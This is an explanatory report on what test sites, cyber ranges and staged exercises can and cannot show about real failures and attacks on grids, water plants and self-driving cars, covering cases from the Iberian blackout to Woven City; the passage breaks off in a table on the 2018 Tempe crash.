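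Failures can also spread from one utility to another. Water pumps and traffic signals need electricity, and many power stations need water for cooling. At Borrego Springs, the grid supplies large agricultural pumps. A simulation of the grid alone can show that the pumps have lost power, but not how long the farms' water would last.

### Could a test have revealed the Iberian blackout?

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some areas had no power for up to 16 hours. The blackout stranded people on trains and was the first known to result from excessive voltage, according to The Sun (Malaysia) (2025).

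ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its expert panel's final report on the Iberian blackout in March 2026, and the panel found no single cause. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* reports at least 15 factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and differences in how operators regulated voltage. Voltage rose rapidly, and generators disconnected one after another.

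Automatic protection can make such a failure worse. Generators disconnect to avoid damage when the voltage gets too high. But some also help hold the voltage down, so when they disconnect, it rises further and more generators reach their limits. The grid can collapse this way even when every device follows its settings.

A test of a single protection device could therefore have missed the danger. The test would have revealed a device that disconnected too early, but a device that worked as designed would have passed.

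A hardware-in-the-loop test of one power plant could have shown more, because the simulated voltage would have changed after the plant disconnected. The Bronzeville tests included a similar case, in which strong sun and low demand caused high voltage. But a single controller coordinated that microgrid's power sources, while Spain and Portugal had many plants and no single controller.

A test town with several generators might have produced a small chain of disconnections if someone had thought to test high voltage together with the right settings, but its power lines would have been too short to reproduce oscillations across the peninsula.

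A simulation of the whole grid that used the real settings of its power plants, with actual controllers connected for the most common types, would have had the best chance of revealing the problem in advance. Even then, engineers would have needed good measurements to check the model. Digital Substation, an industry website, reports that investigators could not fully reconstruct the oscillations before the blackout because the grid had too few synchronised sensors.

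According to heise online, the panel recommends that solar plants help control the voltage in future. This will need the same kind of test. A laboratory can check that one plant controls voltage correctly, but many plants adjusting it at once could work against each other. Engineers would need to test many controllers on the same simulated grid to find out.

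## Can a test team stand in for real attackers?

The Iberian blackout had technical causes, but other utilities have lost control of their equipment to attackers. To prepare for this, some organisations build working copies of infrastructure and have a test team, often called a red team, attack them. These copies are a type of cyber range, an isolated network for rehearsing or measuring attack and defence. Developers also use cyber ranges to evaluate AI agents.

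A test team that breaks in proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt proves much less, because a real attacker may have more time, other ways in and no rules to follow.

### The FBI's mock town

The FBI opened its Kinetic Cyber Range, an indoor mock town in Huntsville, Alabama, in February 2025. It covers 22,000 square feet and includes houses, hotel rooms, a hospital, a gas station and a power company. HSToday's *Inside the FBI’s Massive Kinetic Cyber Range in Huntsville*, which reprints the FBI's own account, says the buildings run the same kinds of email, firewalls and account software as real businesses. A data centre holds more than 200 working servers. Role players act as business owners, executives and lawyers.

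Jacobs reports in *The FBI built a fake town in Alabama* that the town has no connection to outside networks, so staff can run real malware there. NDTV reports that instructors launch the attacks and trainees have to restore services. In one exercise, ransomware (malware that locks data until the victim pays) disables the hospital's network, and role players behave as if patients were in danger. Other exercises cover the investigation after a crime. Trainees remove the control unit from a car, decide which devices to seize from a house, or explain to a company what data they are collecting.

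The instructors base their scenarios on past cases. This suits the town's main purpose of training investigators, but it means the exercises show little about how a hospital would cope with a new kind of attack. The FBI says more than 1,400 people have trained there, but its account includes no test scores and no comparison with people who trained in a classroom.

### A water plant that teams compete to attack

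The Secure Water Treatment testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design is a small but fully working treatment plant. Commercial industrial controllers run its six stages, which include chemical dosing and filtration. Nobody drinks the treated water, which flows back to the first tank.

The university invites outside teams to attack the plant. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (Adepu and Mathur, 2018) describes the first two contests. In 2016, six teams from companies and universities each had 12 hours to observe the plant and three hours to attack it. In 2017, five teams each had two four-hour sessions to prepare, with help from the laboratory's engineer, and two hours to attack.

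The organisers sent the teams technical details of the plant and public papers on the detection systems a month in advance. The teams also received a list of targets. Each team chose to act as an outside criminal, an insider with physical access, or both.

The contests measured whether the detection systems raised an alarm. Adepu and Mathur tested their own system, Water Defense, which checks the plant's readings against physical rules. If the valve into a tank is open, for example, the flow meter next to it should show water moving. The level in the tank should also follow this equation:

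next level = current level + α × (inflow − outflow)

Here, α converts flow into a change in level for a tank of that size. The system raises an alarm if the measured and calculated levels differ by too much on average. An attacker who falsifies the level reading therefore has to make it agree with the flow readings.

Water Defense detected 10 of the 18 attacks in 2016. Six of the eight it missed did not disturb the water treatment while the researchers were watching. One of these blanked the operators' screen, which could be dangerous in a real plant but broke none of the physical rules. Another missed attack interfered with chemical dosing, and Water Defense had no rules about water chemistry.

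The researchers added rules for 2017 and ran them in two places. The version inside the controllers caught 21 of 31 attacks. The version that read the plant's central database caught 24, because three attacks falsified data in the database that the controllers never used. A detection system with good rules can therefore miss an attack because of where it gets its data.

Both versions missed attacks that interrupted sensor signals for a few seconds, because the controllers kept using the last value they had received. Adepu and Mathur expect that longer interruptions would have triggered an alarm. The short time slots may therefore have made Water Defense look worse than it was. But the short slots also ruled out attacks that develop slowly over weeks, which might be harder to detect.

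Contest teams still get only short slots on the testbed. In 2025, finalists had four hours of access to the live testbed after a 48-hour qualifying round, according to SUTD's *CISS 2025* (2025). SUTD's *CISS 2025 Finals Briefing* (2025) also lists one three-hour session for each team to get familiar with the system beforehand.

### Detectors trained on recorded attacks

The Singapore testbed has had much wider influence through its recordings, which researchers use to train and compare attack detectors. The best-known dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days with a total of 36 attacks. Many of the detectors use machine learning to model normal readings and flag anything unusual.

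The recordings are easier to work with than data from a plant under real attack would be. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the attackers usually did not try to hide the changes they caused. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) found that the times of one attack did not match the official list.

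Attacks are also far too common in the data, as *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) points out. In the version used by *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), 12.14 per cent of the 449,919 readings come from attacks. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of attack readings and wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal ones. On this data, about 92 per cent of its alarms would be genuine. At a plant where attacks account for one reading in 100,000, only about one alarm in 1,100 would be genuine. With one reading a second, operators there would get more than 800 false alarms a day and would probably start to ignore them.

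A common scoring rule, called point adjustment, makes detectors look even better. If a detector flags a single reading during an attack, the rule counts every reading in that attack as detected. The effect is large here because one attack lasted 598 minutes, while all the others lasted less than 30. The long attack accounts for about two-thirds of all attack readings. With one reading a second, a program that flagged one reading in 1,000 at random would almost certainly flag at least one during that attack. The rule would then count two-thirds of all attack readings as detected, although the program had flagged only about 0.1 per cent of them.

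*Position* (2024) includes random predictions in its comparison to expose this flaw. It also says researchers should stop using the Singapore data as a benchmark, citing the computer scientist Eamonn Keogh. Some recent work, such as *PhaseNet++* (2026), keeps the data but drops the scoring rule. Attacks make up 21 per cent of the *PhaseNet++* test set, however, so they are still unrealistically common.

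Better scoring would not show whether a detector can recognise a new type of attack. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues tested this in *A False Sense of Security?* (2022), using data from a small gas-pipeline testbed instead of the water plant. They took three published detectors trained on examples of both normal operation and attacks, retrained each one without one category of attack, and tested it on that category.

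One detector caught 97.8 per cent of commands that maliciously changed the pipeline's settings when its training data included examples of them, but only 2.2 per cent when it did not. Another detector's detection rate for a different category of attack fell from 90.3 to 6.3 per cent. However, two of the three detectors still caught almost all attacks in one category they had not seen. Detectors also tended to notice absurd pressure readings even when they had not trained on them, but they tended to miss false readings within the normal range, which a careful attacker would be more likely to use.

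The share of alarms that were genuine hardly changed in these tests, so a developer looking only at that figure would have missed the problem. The results come from three detectors and one simple testbed. Kus and colleagues wanted to include more detectors but could not reproduce their published results.

Moving a detector to another plant is also difficult. Kus and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the success of such a move depends on the detection method. Even the simple tank equation needs a new value of α for a tank of a different size, and a learned detector may need new recordings of normal operation. High scores on the Singapore data are therefore weak evidence that a detector would protect a city's water supply.

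### Restarting a grid on Plum Island

In November 2018, more than 100 people spent a week on government-owned Plum Island, off Long Island, New York, trying to restart a power grid. In the fictional scenario, a cyberattack had cut off the power a month earlier. This was the fourth of seven exercises that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran in a programme to speed up recovery from such attacks.

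Much of the grid was real. *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* (Sobczak, 2018) describes a diesel generator, compact substations in trailers and live power lines at 13.2 kilovolts. CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats* reports 40 or 50 circuit breakers, some of which the attackers had compromised. Staff from real utilities operated the grid, but the two utilities in the exercise were fictional and had no customers. Their most important task was to supply power to a derelict laboratory, which had inflatable figures on top that flapped when the power was on.

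The participants had to perform a black start, which means restarting a grid without outside power. A generator supplies one substation, which supplies the next, until there is enough power to start larger plants. Meanwhile, a DARPA-funded red team kept attacking. Near the end, it wiped data and forced the participants to rebuild much of their network configuration. T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020) explains that the exercise tested recovery rather than prevention, because it assumed that the first attack had already succeeded.

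The operators restored the laboratory's power by the end of the seventh day. The programme aimed to restore service within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider, but this result does not show that a utility could do it. Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018) reports that the red team made its attacks harder whenever the defenders did well. The team had prepared about ten days' worth of attacks for the seven-day exercise. The organisers mainly wanted to find the limits of new tools for checking which parts of the grid had power, isolating healthy equipment and diagnosing attacks.

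They found several:

- Researchers spent a whole day investigating a supposed attack that was really an ordinary anomaly in the grid.
- Some tools did not work as planned, and others worked but presented information in a form that operators could not easily use.
- Rain grounded a balloon that was supposed to detect where electricity was flowing.
- Many tools needed help from their developers, who took an hour or two to arrive by ferry. In a national blackout, Defense One notes, the wait could be days.

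The repeated exercises gave the developers a chance to fix such problems. By the last one, in October 2020, utility staff and the National Guard were running the tools themselves, according to DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021). DARPA says the tools proved able to catch threats, but it was assessing its own programme. It also acknowledges that responders still lacked a good way to examine infected grid devices. The Department of Energy later turned the exercises into a training programme for utilities, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

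### What a real adversary does differently

The statistical methods for estimating crash rates do not work for attacks. Suppose a controller resists 999 of 1,000 possible attacks. Attackers who chose at random would succeed once in 1,000 attempts, but an attacker who discovers the weakness can use it every time, at every utility with the same equipment. For the same reason, Water Defense's 24 catches out of 31 do not mean it has a 77 per cent chance of catching the next attacker.

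In late July 2026, attackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota over two days, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. The FBI confirmed similar attacks in at least seven states. The mayor of Braham, one of the affected towns, told NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) that the attackers were targeting vulnerable technology and not his town in particular. Officials suspected groups linked to Iran, but this was still only a suspicion when *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reviewed the evidence on 20 August.

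Attackers can also reach a utility through its suppliers. In October 2026, a suspected cyber incident at CUSI disrupted utility bill payments in several states (Topping, 2026, *Suspected cyber incident at CUSI disrupts utility bill payments*). Even a thorough test of a utility's own pumps and controllers would not have revealed that risk.

Attackers can also get in by deceiving or bribing staff. The Singapore contests let teams act as insiders, but the organisers gave them access, so the contests did not test how staff would respond to such attempts.

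Participants in an exercise also know that an attack is coming, so the exercise can't measure how long they would take to suspect one. On Plum Island, participants mistook a normal anomaly for an attack. In Braham, a water operator found on a Monday morning that a pump had stopped, and the town learned of the wider attack only after contacting state IT staff.

Real attackers adapt in order to win. The Plum Island red team also adapted, but its job was to keep the exercise difficult but possible. In the 2017 Singapore contest, the teams prepared their attacks in advance and had two hours to demonstrate them, which left little time to respond to the defences.

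Test teams have some advantages over real attackers, since they can be given a plant's technical documents and an engineer's help, which few criminals get. A well-informed team's failure is more reassuring than the failure of a team that started with nothing, but only for the targets and methods it was allowed to try.

### Plum Island compared with an attack in Poland

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, concludes that the attackers' only aim was destruction. Like the Plum Island red team, they used data-wiping software. They breached control systems but did not disrupt energy production or distribution, according to Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy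 control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026).

The 2018 exercise was harsher in one respect, since it began with a total blackout. But it lacked several features of the Polish attack:

- **A date that the attackers chose.** They struck just before New Year, during cold weather and snowstorms. The participants on Plum Island knew when their exercise would start and finish.
- **People who depended on the service.** If the Polish plant had stopped, homes could have lost their heating in winter. On the island, some inflatable figures would have gone limp.
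- **Many separate sites.** Poland had to deal with attacks on dozens of sites in one day, while the exercise had two fictional utilities and a large team of experts close by.
- **The break-in itself.** The exercise started after the attackers were already inside. In Poland, investigators had to work out how they got in. In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed an attack on a second heat-and-power plant, where the attackers had used a previously unobserved route involving a private mobile-data network.
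- **Lasting uncertainty.** The investigation at the second plant took more than three months. Experts also disagree about who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blamed one Russia-linked group, while the security companies ESET and Dragos had moderate confidence that it was another. On Plum Island, the organisers knew exactly what the red team had done.

The Polish attack does not show whether the Plum Island tools would work in a real emergency, because Poland did not need a black start.

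### What the exercises are still good for

These differences limit what we can learn about security from an exercise, but a staged attack can still reveal a real weakness. The Singapore teams showed that Water Defense had no rules for water chemistry, a gap that a real attacker could also have exploited. Exercises can also correct false expectations. The US military has cut the power to some of its bases to see how they cope. According to MIT News, former assistant defence secretary Robert McMahon said that senior leaders had not realised how much events would differ from what they expected.

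Test sites can measure recovery time if the organisers choose one attack in advance, use it unchanged for every team, and run the test for long enough. After a ransomware attack in March 2026, operators at the water plant in Minot, North Dakota, read gauges by hand for 16 hours. National Law Review's *Water Treatment Facility Downed with Ransomware Attack* reports that the city then took more than two weeks to set up a new server. A week-long exercise would have ended before the plant had fully recovered.

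Manual operation provides the best evidence for training. One of the Plum Island utilities first restored power by sending workers to flip switches by hand. Sobczak notes that Ukrainian utilities did the same after a cyberattack in 2015 and restored power within hours. In Braham, workers restored water in a couple of hours by running the pump manually, and most of the other utilities attacked that July also kept running manually. Operators can practise manual operation at a test site without risking anyone's water or electricity.

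Reaching enough operators is harder. Twelve private-sector organisations sent teams to the Plum Island exercises over two years, while the United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems alone. Many are small utilities like Braham's, which serves about 1,700 people and would struggle to send its operators away for a week.

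## What is missing when nobody lives in the town?

An empty town lacks ordinary people as well as attackers. Residents would supply three things:

- **Variety.** People cross the road with prams, on crutches or while looking at a phone, and some can't see the car at all.
- **Reaction.** A person who sees a car slow down may speed up, wait, or wave it through, and the car then has to respond to that.
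- **Change over time.** People learn what a machine does and adjust their habits, so a street may behave differently a year after the machine arrives.

A dummy on a robotic platform can supply some of the variety missing from an empty town, but it does not learn or react to the car as a person would. Tongji University's reactive platforms follow a computer's instructions, so their movements are not evidence of what a pedestrian would do.

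The number of collisions can change as people learn how a car behaves, even if the car stays the same. Suppose track tests show that a car hits one in 10,000 pedestrians who step out 15 metres ahead of it. If 100 people a day do this, the car will hit someone about every 100 days. If people discover that the car stops for them and 500 a day start stepping out, it will hit someone about every 20 days. A test town can measure the one-in-10,000 rate, but not how often people will step out.

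### A game of chicken at the crossing

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to predict how pedestrians would treat self-driving cars. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian and a car at a crossing are in a similar position, since each gets through sooner if the other gives way, but a collision is bad for both.

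The following payoffs are invented to illustrate the argument. A pedestrian who crosses at once gains 1 point for the time saved, and a car that stops loses 1. In a collision, the pedestrian loses far more than the people in the car.

| | Car stops | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian +1, car −1 | Pedestrian −1,000, car −50 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian 0, car −1 | Pedestrian 0, car 0 |

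When a pedestrian wants to cross in front of a car, two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its choice alone. Either the pedestrian steps out and the car stops, or the pedestrian waits and the car keeps going. On most streets today the pedestrian waits, even with the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted.

Let q be the chance that the car fails to stop. The pedestrian's average payoff from stepping out is:

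(1 − q) × 1 − q × 1,000

The pedestrian's average payoff from stepping out rises as cars get safer, and it is positive only if q, the chance that the car fails to stop, is below 1 in 1,001. If a human driver fails to stop once in 100 times, the average payoff is about −9, so the pedestrian waits. If a self-driving car fails once in 100,000 times, the average payoff is about +0.99, so the pedestrian may as well go.

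The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that the prediction depends on pedestrians knowing which cars drive themselves. If they can't tell, they have to judge the risk by the average car. At the failure rates above, stepping out would be worth the risk only once about 90 per cent of cars drove themselves. People could change their behaviour much sooner around robotaxis with conspicuous sensors on the roof.

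The car also needs room to stop. In one of its failed left-turn cases, Autoware braked at no more than 3 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 20 mph needs 13 metres to stop, even if it starts braking instantly. A pedestrian who has often seen such a car stop from 20 metres away might wrongly trust it to stop from 10.

Millard-Ball (2016) expects wider effects too in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of the argument for planners. Cyclists would ride in the middle of the lane, and self-driving cars might cut in front of one another because they could rely on the other car to brake. After a Super Bowl, 70,000 spectators might each tell their car to creep round the block until they came out. Planners could respond by fencing off the pavements or by giving more streets to pedestrians. These outcomes depend on many people and cars making the same choice,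 so testing one car on a closed course would not reveal them.

### Surveys and virtual streets

Millard-Ball's result comes from a model. He told UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* that he had not tried stepping in front of a self-driving car himself, because he always noticed them a bit too late.

*Wait or cross?* (2026) reports two earlier surveys that give the prediction some support. Zhao and colleagues (2022) asked 493 people in Australia about crossing in risky situations. Respondents reported a significantly higher intention to cross in front of self-driving cars than in front of human drivers, and saw less risk in it. In the second survey, 589 people in China watched virtual videos of a crossing without signals. Those who trusted self-driving cars more were more willing to cross, but people still tended to wait when the car was fast or close. Both surveys recorded only what people said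 they would do, with no real car approaching.

Virtual reality comes closer to a real crossing. Participants wear a headset and decide when to walk across a simulated road. *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles* explains that this method is appealing because real self-driving cars are expensive and walking in front of a prototype could endanger volunteers.

For *Gentlemen on the Road* (2020), researchers built a copy of a typical small street in Korea. Most participants said they crossed it much as they usually would, but several were more cautious. One could not see a driver and assumed the car would not give way. Others said the virtual cars made them take more risks, such as crossing without looking, unless the vehicle was large. In Millard-Ball's model, every pedestrian knows the car will stop, but many of these participants were still trying to work out what it would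 do.

Pedestrians crossed rather slowly when the car stopped quickly, and they took longer to decide whether it was stopping for them when it stopped slowly. A dummy would cross the same way in either case, so a test that counts only collisions would give both ways of braking the same score.

*A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) warns that participants may come to expect the car to stop every time and step onto the road immediately. The review treats this as a possible flaw in an experiment, but Millard-Ball predicts that pedestrians will behave the same way on real streets. In 22 of the 31 studies reviewed, the car gave way only some of the time, which makes this habit harder to form. Experiments designed this way show more about people who are unsure of the car than about people who have learned to rely on it.

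Most of the virtual cars in the review also drove at a set speed or braked along a fixed curve, so they did not respond to the participant. *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a more realistic set-up in which several cars negotiate with the pedestrian in real time. *How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) studied learning, using some cars that negotiated and showed a yellow signal and others that refused to give way and showed a blue one. People who trusted the yellow signal tended to end up with a better opinion of self-driving cars. Those who crossed most aggressively were less likely to change their minds, which matters because they may cause the most sudden stops. But the study measured opinions, and a better opinion does not necessarily mean a riskier crossing.

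To test Millard-Ball's prediction properly, researchers would need to film the same real crossings before robotaxis arrive, a month afterwards and a year afterwards. They would count how many people step out per 100 approaching cars and measure how close the car is when they do. Filming similar crossings without robotaxis would show whether people had become bolder for some other reason.

### What people do around deployed vehicles

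Self-driving services used by the public have already revealed some reactions that tests with dummies could not. At the Tokyo Paralympics in 2021, self-driving Toyota buses called e-Palettes carried people around the athletes' village until one hit a visually impaired pedestrian. *Toyota resumes e-Palette services at Paralympic Games after collision* (Butcher, 2021) reports that the organisers suspended the service and restarted it within days.

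According to Toyota's account in Carmudi's *Toyota e-Palette resumes operation after pedestrian collision in Olympic Village*, the operator on board the bus had begun to slow down, and the sensors detected the pedestrian and triggered the automatic brakes. The operator also applied the emergency brakes, but the bus still hit the pedestrian before it stopped.

Toyota promised louder approach sounds, a better manual control system, more training for operators, and more staff on the buses and among the pedestrians. The organisers also arranged to give the athletes guidelines on walking in the village. A track test with a dummy could have measured the stopping distance, but it couldn't have shown whether a person who can't see the bus would hear it and wait, or whether guidelines would help.

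Some people interfere with the cars on purpose. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters disabled driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stayed still, so the protesters were exploiting the same caution as Millard-Ball's pedestrians do. Testers in an empty town could easily put a cone on a car, but they would not learn how many residents would want to do the same.

Firefighters in the same city complained that driverless cars got in the way at emergencies. At a fire, a police officer may wave a human driver backwards, over a kerb or through a red light. An actor can make those gestures on a test track, but at a real emergency the officer may be busy with something else and expect the car to understand after one wave.

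Self-driving cars may also surprise the drivers behind them. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions, and many of the reports describe a human driver rear-ending the car. This does not prove that the cars brake strangely, since people often rear-end ordinary cars too. To find out, investigators would need to compare rear-end crashes per mile for self-driving and ordinary cars on the same streets, and check whether the self-driving car had stopped for something that most people would have driven past.

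### Role-players and virtual pedestrians

Test sites can hire people to play residents, but hired people may not do everything residents would. Machine Design admits in its article on CITE that customers use and abuse products in ways their inventors never imagined.

Role-players are useful for testing whether a car recognises a raised hand, a group that splits in two or someone getting out of a wheelchair. They are less useful for measuring how often people do these things, because they act on instructions. They also have no real reason to hurry, and a day on the track gives them little time to form habits.

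Testers can't safely ask a person to step out so late that the car has to brake as hard as it can, so they use a dummy, which can't react. The tests therefore include human reactions only in the gentler encounters.

Virtual pedestrians avoid the risk of injuring a real one. The Mcity system can already draw virtual cars into a real car's camera images, and testers could add people in the same way. A scripted figure would be no more responsive than a dummy, but a volunteer in a headset could control the figure instead, from a safe distance. The volunteer would see the car approach, and the car's camera images would show the figure stepping out.

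A volunteer wearing a virtual-reality headset would still know that the car could not hurt them. In *Gentlemen on the Road*, one participant became more careful after a virtual crash, so simulated danger can affect people. Others took more risks because the cars were virtual. A tester who saw volunteers behaving boldly would have to work out how much of that was due to the headset and how much to the car. Repeating the experiment with virtual human drivers would help, because the headset's effect should be similar in both experiments.

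### Why traffic models may predict the wrong behaviour

Simulators usually rely on models fitted to recorded traffic. These models estimate how likely a person is to step into the road or change lanes, for example, given the distance and speed of the nearest vehicle. If nearly all the vehicles in the recordings had human drivers, the estimates reflect how cautious people are around human drivers.

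Suppose pedestrians in the recordings step out 2 times in 100 when a car is 20 metres away. The model will make simulated pedestrians step out just as often in front of a self-driving car. If real people trust that car and step out 10 times in 100, the simulator will produce a fifth of the true number of encounters and, if the risk in each encounter stays the same, a fifth of the true number of these pedestrians hit. If people distrust the car and keep back, the estimate will be too high. The mixed reactions in virtual reality make it hard to say in advance which error is more likely.

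Models of drivers have the same weakness. A driver who knows that a self-driving car always leaves a gap may be quicker to cut into it, and a driver behind the car may wrongly expect it to go through an amber light. The Michigan simulator's crash rate matched the state's records, but those records come from a period when almost all drivers were human.

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in the 1970s that patterns in past data can stop holding when a new policy gives people a reason to act differently. A car that always gives way can change people's behavior in the same way.

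Developers can refit the model with new recordings of people around robotaxis, but they get these recordings only after deployment. People may also behave differently in a city with thousands of robotaxis than in one that just got its first. A software update that makes the car more assertive could change their behavior too.

A tester can at least find out how much the uncertainty matters by varying how often simulated pedestrians step out. If the car remains acceptably safe when they do so five or ten times as often, the exact rate is less important. If doubling the rate changes whether the car is acceptably safe, the tester needs evidence from real streets.

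### Woven City: a test site with residents

Toyota tests new products on people who live in its Woven City, near Mount Fuji. Products start in a workshop, move to a closed test field and then reach the residential area, according to Toyota (2026).

The first residents, who moved in during September 2025, were Toyota Group employees and their families, according to Woven by Toyota (2025), the subsidiary that develops the site. InsideEVs' *I Went To Toyota's City Of The Future* (2026) reports that about six months later 100 people lived there, and all 50 households had links to Toyota.

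By September 2026, about 160 people in 80 households lived in Toyota's Woven City, including people from the surrounding area, according to Mynavi News' *トヨタの実証都市「Woven City」、始動から1年で約30件の実証が進行* (2026). 24tv.ua's *Что тестируют в городе будущего Toyota Woven City* describes the 160 only as test participants, so some may live elsewhere.

Residents had taken part in about 30 trials by then. They include:

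- **Home robots.** Eleven households have robots that tidy up and carry things. Mynavi News reports that the robots have carried out more than 1,000 tasks, but not how many attempts failed.
- **A coffee shop.** AI analyses how customers behave, with the aim of studying how coffee affects concentration. The project measures more than 300 aspects of their behaviour, according to iMagazine's *Poligon Toyoty wychodzi poza mury* (2026).
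- **Shared cars.** A three-wheeled robot leads an empty car from the garage to the customer, controlling its steering and brakes wirelessly from about 10 feet ahead. In the demonstration that InsideEVs saw, a person sat in the driver's seat as a precaution, and the ride was not smooth.
- **Street safety.** Cameras at each junction look for dangers such as a person running across, so that the system can warn an approaching driver.

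The trials at Woven City have so far shown little about how people adapt to self-driving vehicles. Humans were still driving the e-Palette buses when InsideEVs visited, and the signals meant to give pedestrians priority did not yet work. Delivery lorries stay outside the city and robots carry parcels through tunnels, so residents meet less traffic than in an ordinary town. The reporter saw hardly anyone on the streets, but it was raining. In August 2026, Toyota's *New technologies developed, tested and refined at Woven City* (2026) described many projects but gave no results on how residents behaved around them.

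The site has exposed faults that might not appear in a short test. A Woven by Toyota executive told InsideEVs that a traffic light had stayed red for half an hour, all the city's lights had come on in the middle of the night, and three people once had to push a stuck robot out of the way. Residents can also tell engineers which faults matter most to them.

### How the volunteers differ from the public

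Woven City selects its residents, so they are not a random sample. Under its terms for the 25 or so households due to move in from March 2027, residents must already live in Shizuoka Prefecture and have a "passion for 'expanding mobility'". They must follow the site's safety rules, stay positive when equipment breaks down, cope with some instructions in English and be able to use the digital services. Everyone in the household must agree to share data and appear in the media. The lease lasts two years, and the whole household must attend two events before moving in.

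Toyota received more than 1,000 applications, although Mynavi News attributes them to a 2025 call for residents and iMagazine to the one in August 2026. There are far fewer homes than applicants, so Toyota can choose who lives there. Someone who dislikes robots or refuses to share data is unlikely to apply, and a Toyota employee may hesitate to put a traffic cone on the company's bus.

Tests in Woven City will therefore probably show less deliberate obstruction than vehicles would meet on public roads. It is harder to predict whether residents will step out in front of vehicles more or less often than the public does. They may trust the vehicles more and take more risks, or they may know the vehicles' limits and take fewer. The site rules also ask residents to be considerate, which could make them more careful than they would be elsewhere.

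A town with few residents can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose one person in 1,000 crosses the road in a way that confuses a particular car. Even if Toyota chose residents at random, a group of 160 would have only a 15 per cent chance of including such a person. With the 2,000 residents Toyota eventually wants, the chance would rise to 86 per cent. A longer trial would not solve this, because it would mostly record the same people crossing again.

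A small, stable group of residents is good for studying how people change. Toyota could compare the same Woven City residents' behaviour in their first week and after a year, which it can't easily do with strangers on a public street. It could also compare residents with the city's planned "One Day Weavers", visitors who try products for a day. If residents step out closer to a self-driving bus than visitors do, experience may be the reason, although both groups chose to come.

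The street-safety system will soon be used around people who did not choose to take part. Woven by Toyota (2026) agreed with Shizuoka Prefecture in September 2026 to try it across the prefecture, and iMagazine reports that the equipment will go into official cars by the end of March 2027. If Toyota records the same kinds of behaviour on those roads as in Woven City, it could measure how much its volunteers differ from everyone else.

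## What can a planned test say about conditions nobody planned for?

A planned test shows how a car handles a situation someone thought to describe. Failures on public roads often involve a situation nobody described, or one that some people in the company knew about but the software's designers left out. A fatal crash in 2018, a pedestrian dragged under a robotaxi in 2023 and a citywide power cut in 2025 differ in how much a test town could have helped. Unlike a list of planned tests, incident records from live operation can also give a rough estimate of how many surprises are still to come.

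### Known and unknown hazards

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the standard also known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, as when a car can't perceive its surroundings correctly or makes decisions that differ from what people expect. The standard sorts situations by whether developers know about them and whether the car is safe in them:

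| | Car is safe | Car is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known situation** | Autoware stops for a pedestrian at a crosswalk | Autoware brakes too weakly when another car turns across its path |
| **Unknown situation** | The car copes with something that nobody tested | The car fails in a situation that nobody has described |

A scripted scenario is always a known one, because someone has to describe it before anyone can stage it. The test shows whether the scenario is safe or hazardous for the system, and a repair can make a hazardous one safe. Hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified are harder to address. Ansys, which sells simulation software, describes the priority as finding hazardous situations and turning them from unknown into known.

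The standard has separate chapters for evaluating known and unknown scenarios. The 2022 edition added a chapter on the manufacturer's monitoring for problems after customers start using a function. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), an earlier draft, notes that a gap in a car's specification can also be known or unknown at a given time. One of its examples is a system that can't handle uncommon road signs.

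Physical tests sometimes turn up unknown problems by accident. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, describe tests of a self-driving golf cart on rollers in a small room. The testers put a panel in front of the cart, printed with a picture of the back of a car. The recognition software often labelled the panel a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture, and labelled some equipment in the room a fridge. The cart's laser scanner also failed to detect an obstacle in the camera's blind spot, or misjudged how far away it was.

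Neither problem had appeared in a fully virtual test. The blind spot could matter on a road, but the bed came from the test room, since real cars do not have a white border. An artificial site produces its own surprises, which may differ from those on a street.

### Tempe, 2018: a hazard that the software left out

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The official accident report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software made of her:

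| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
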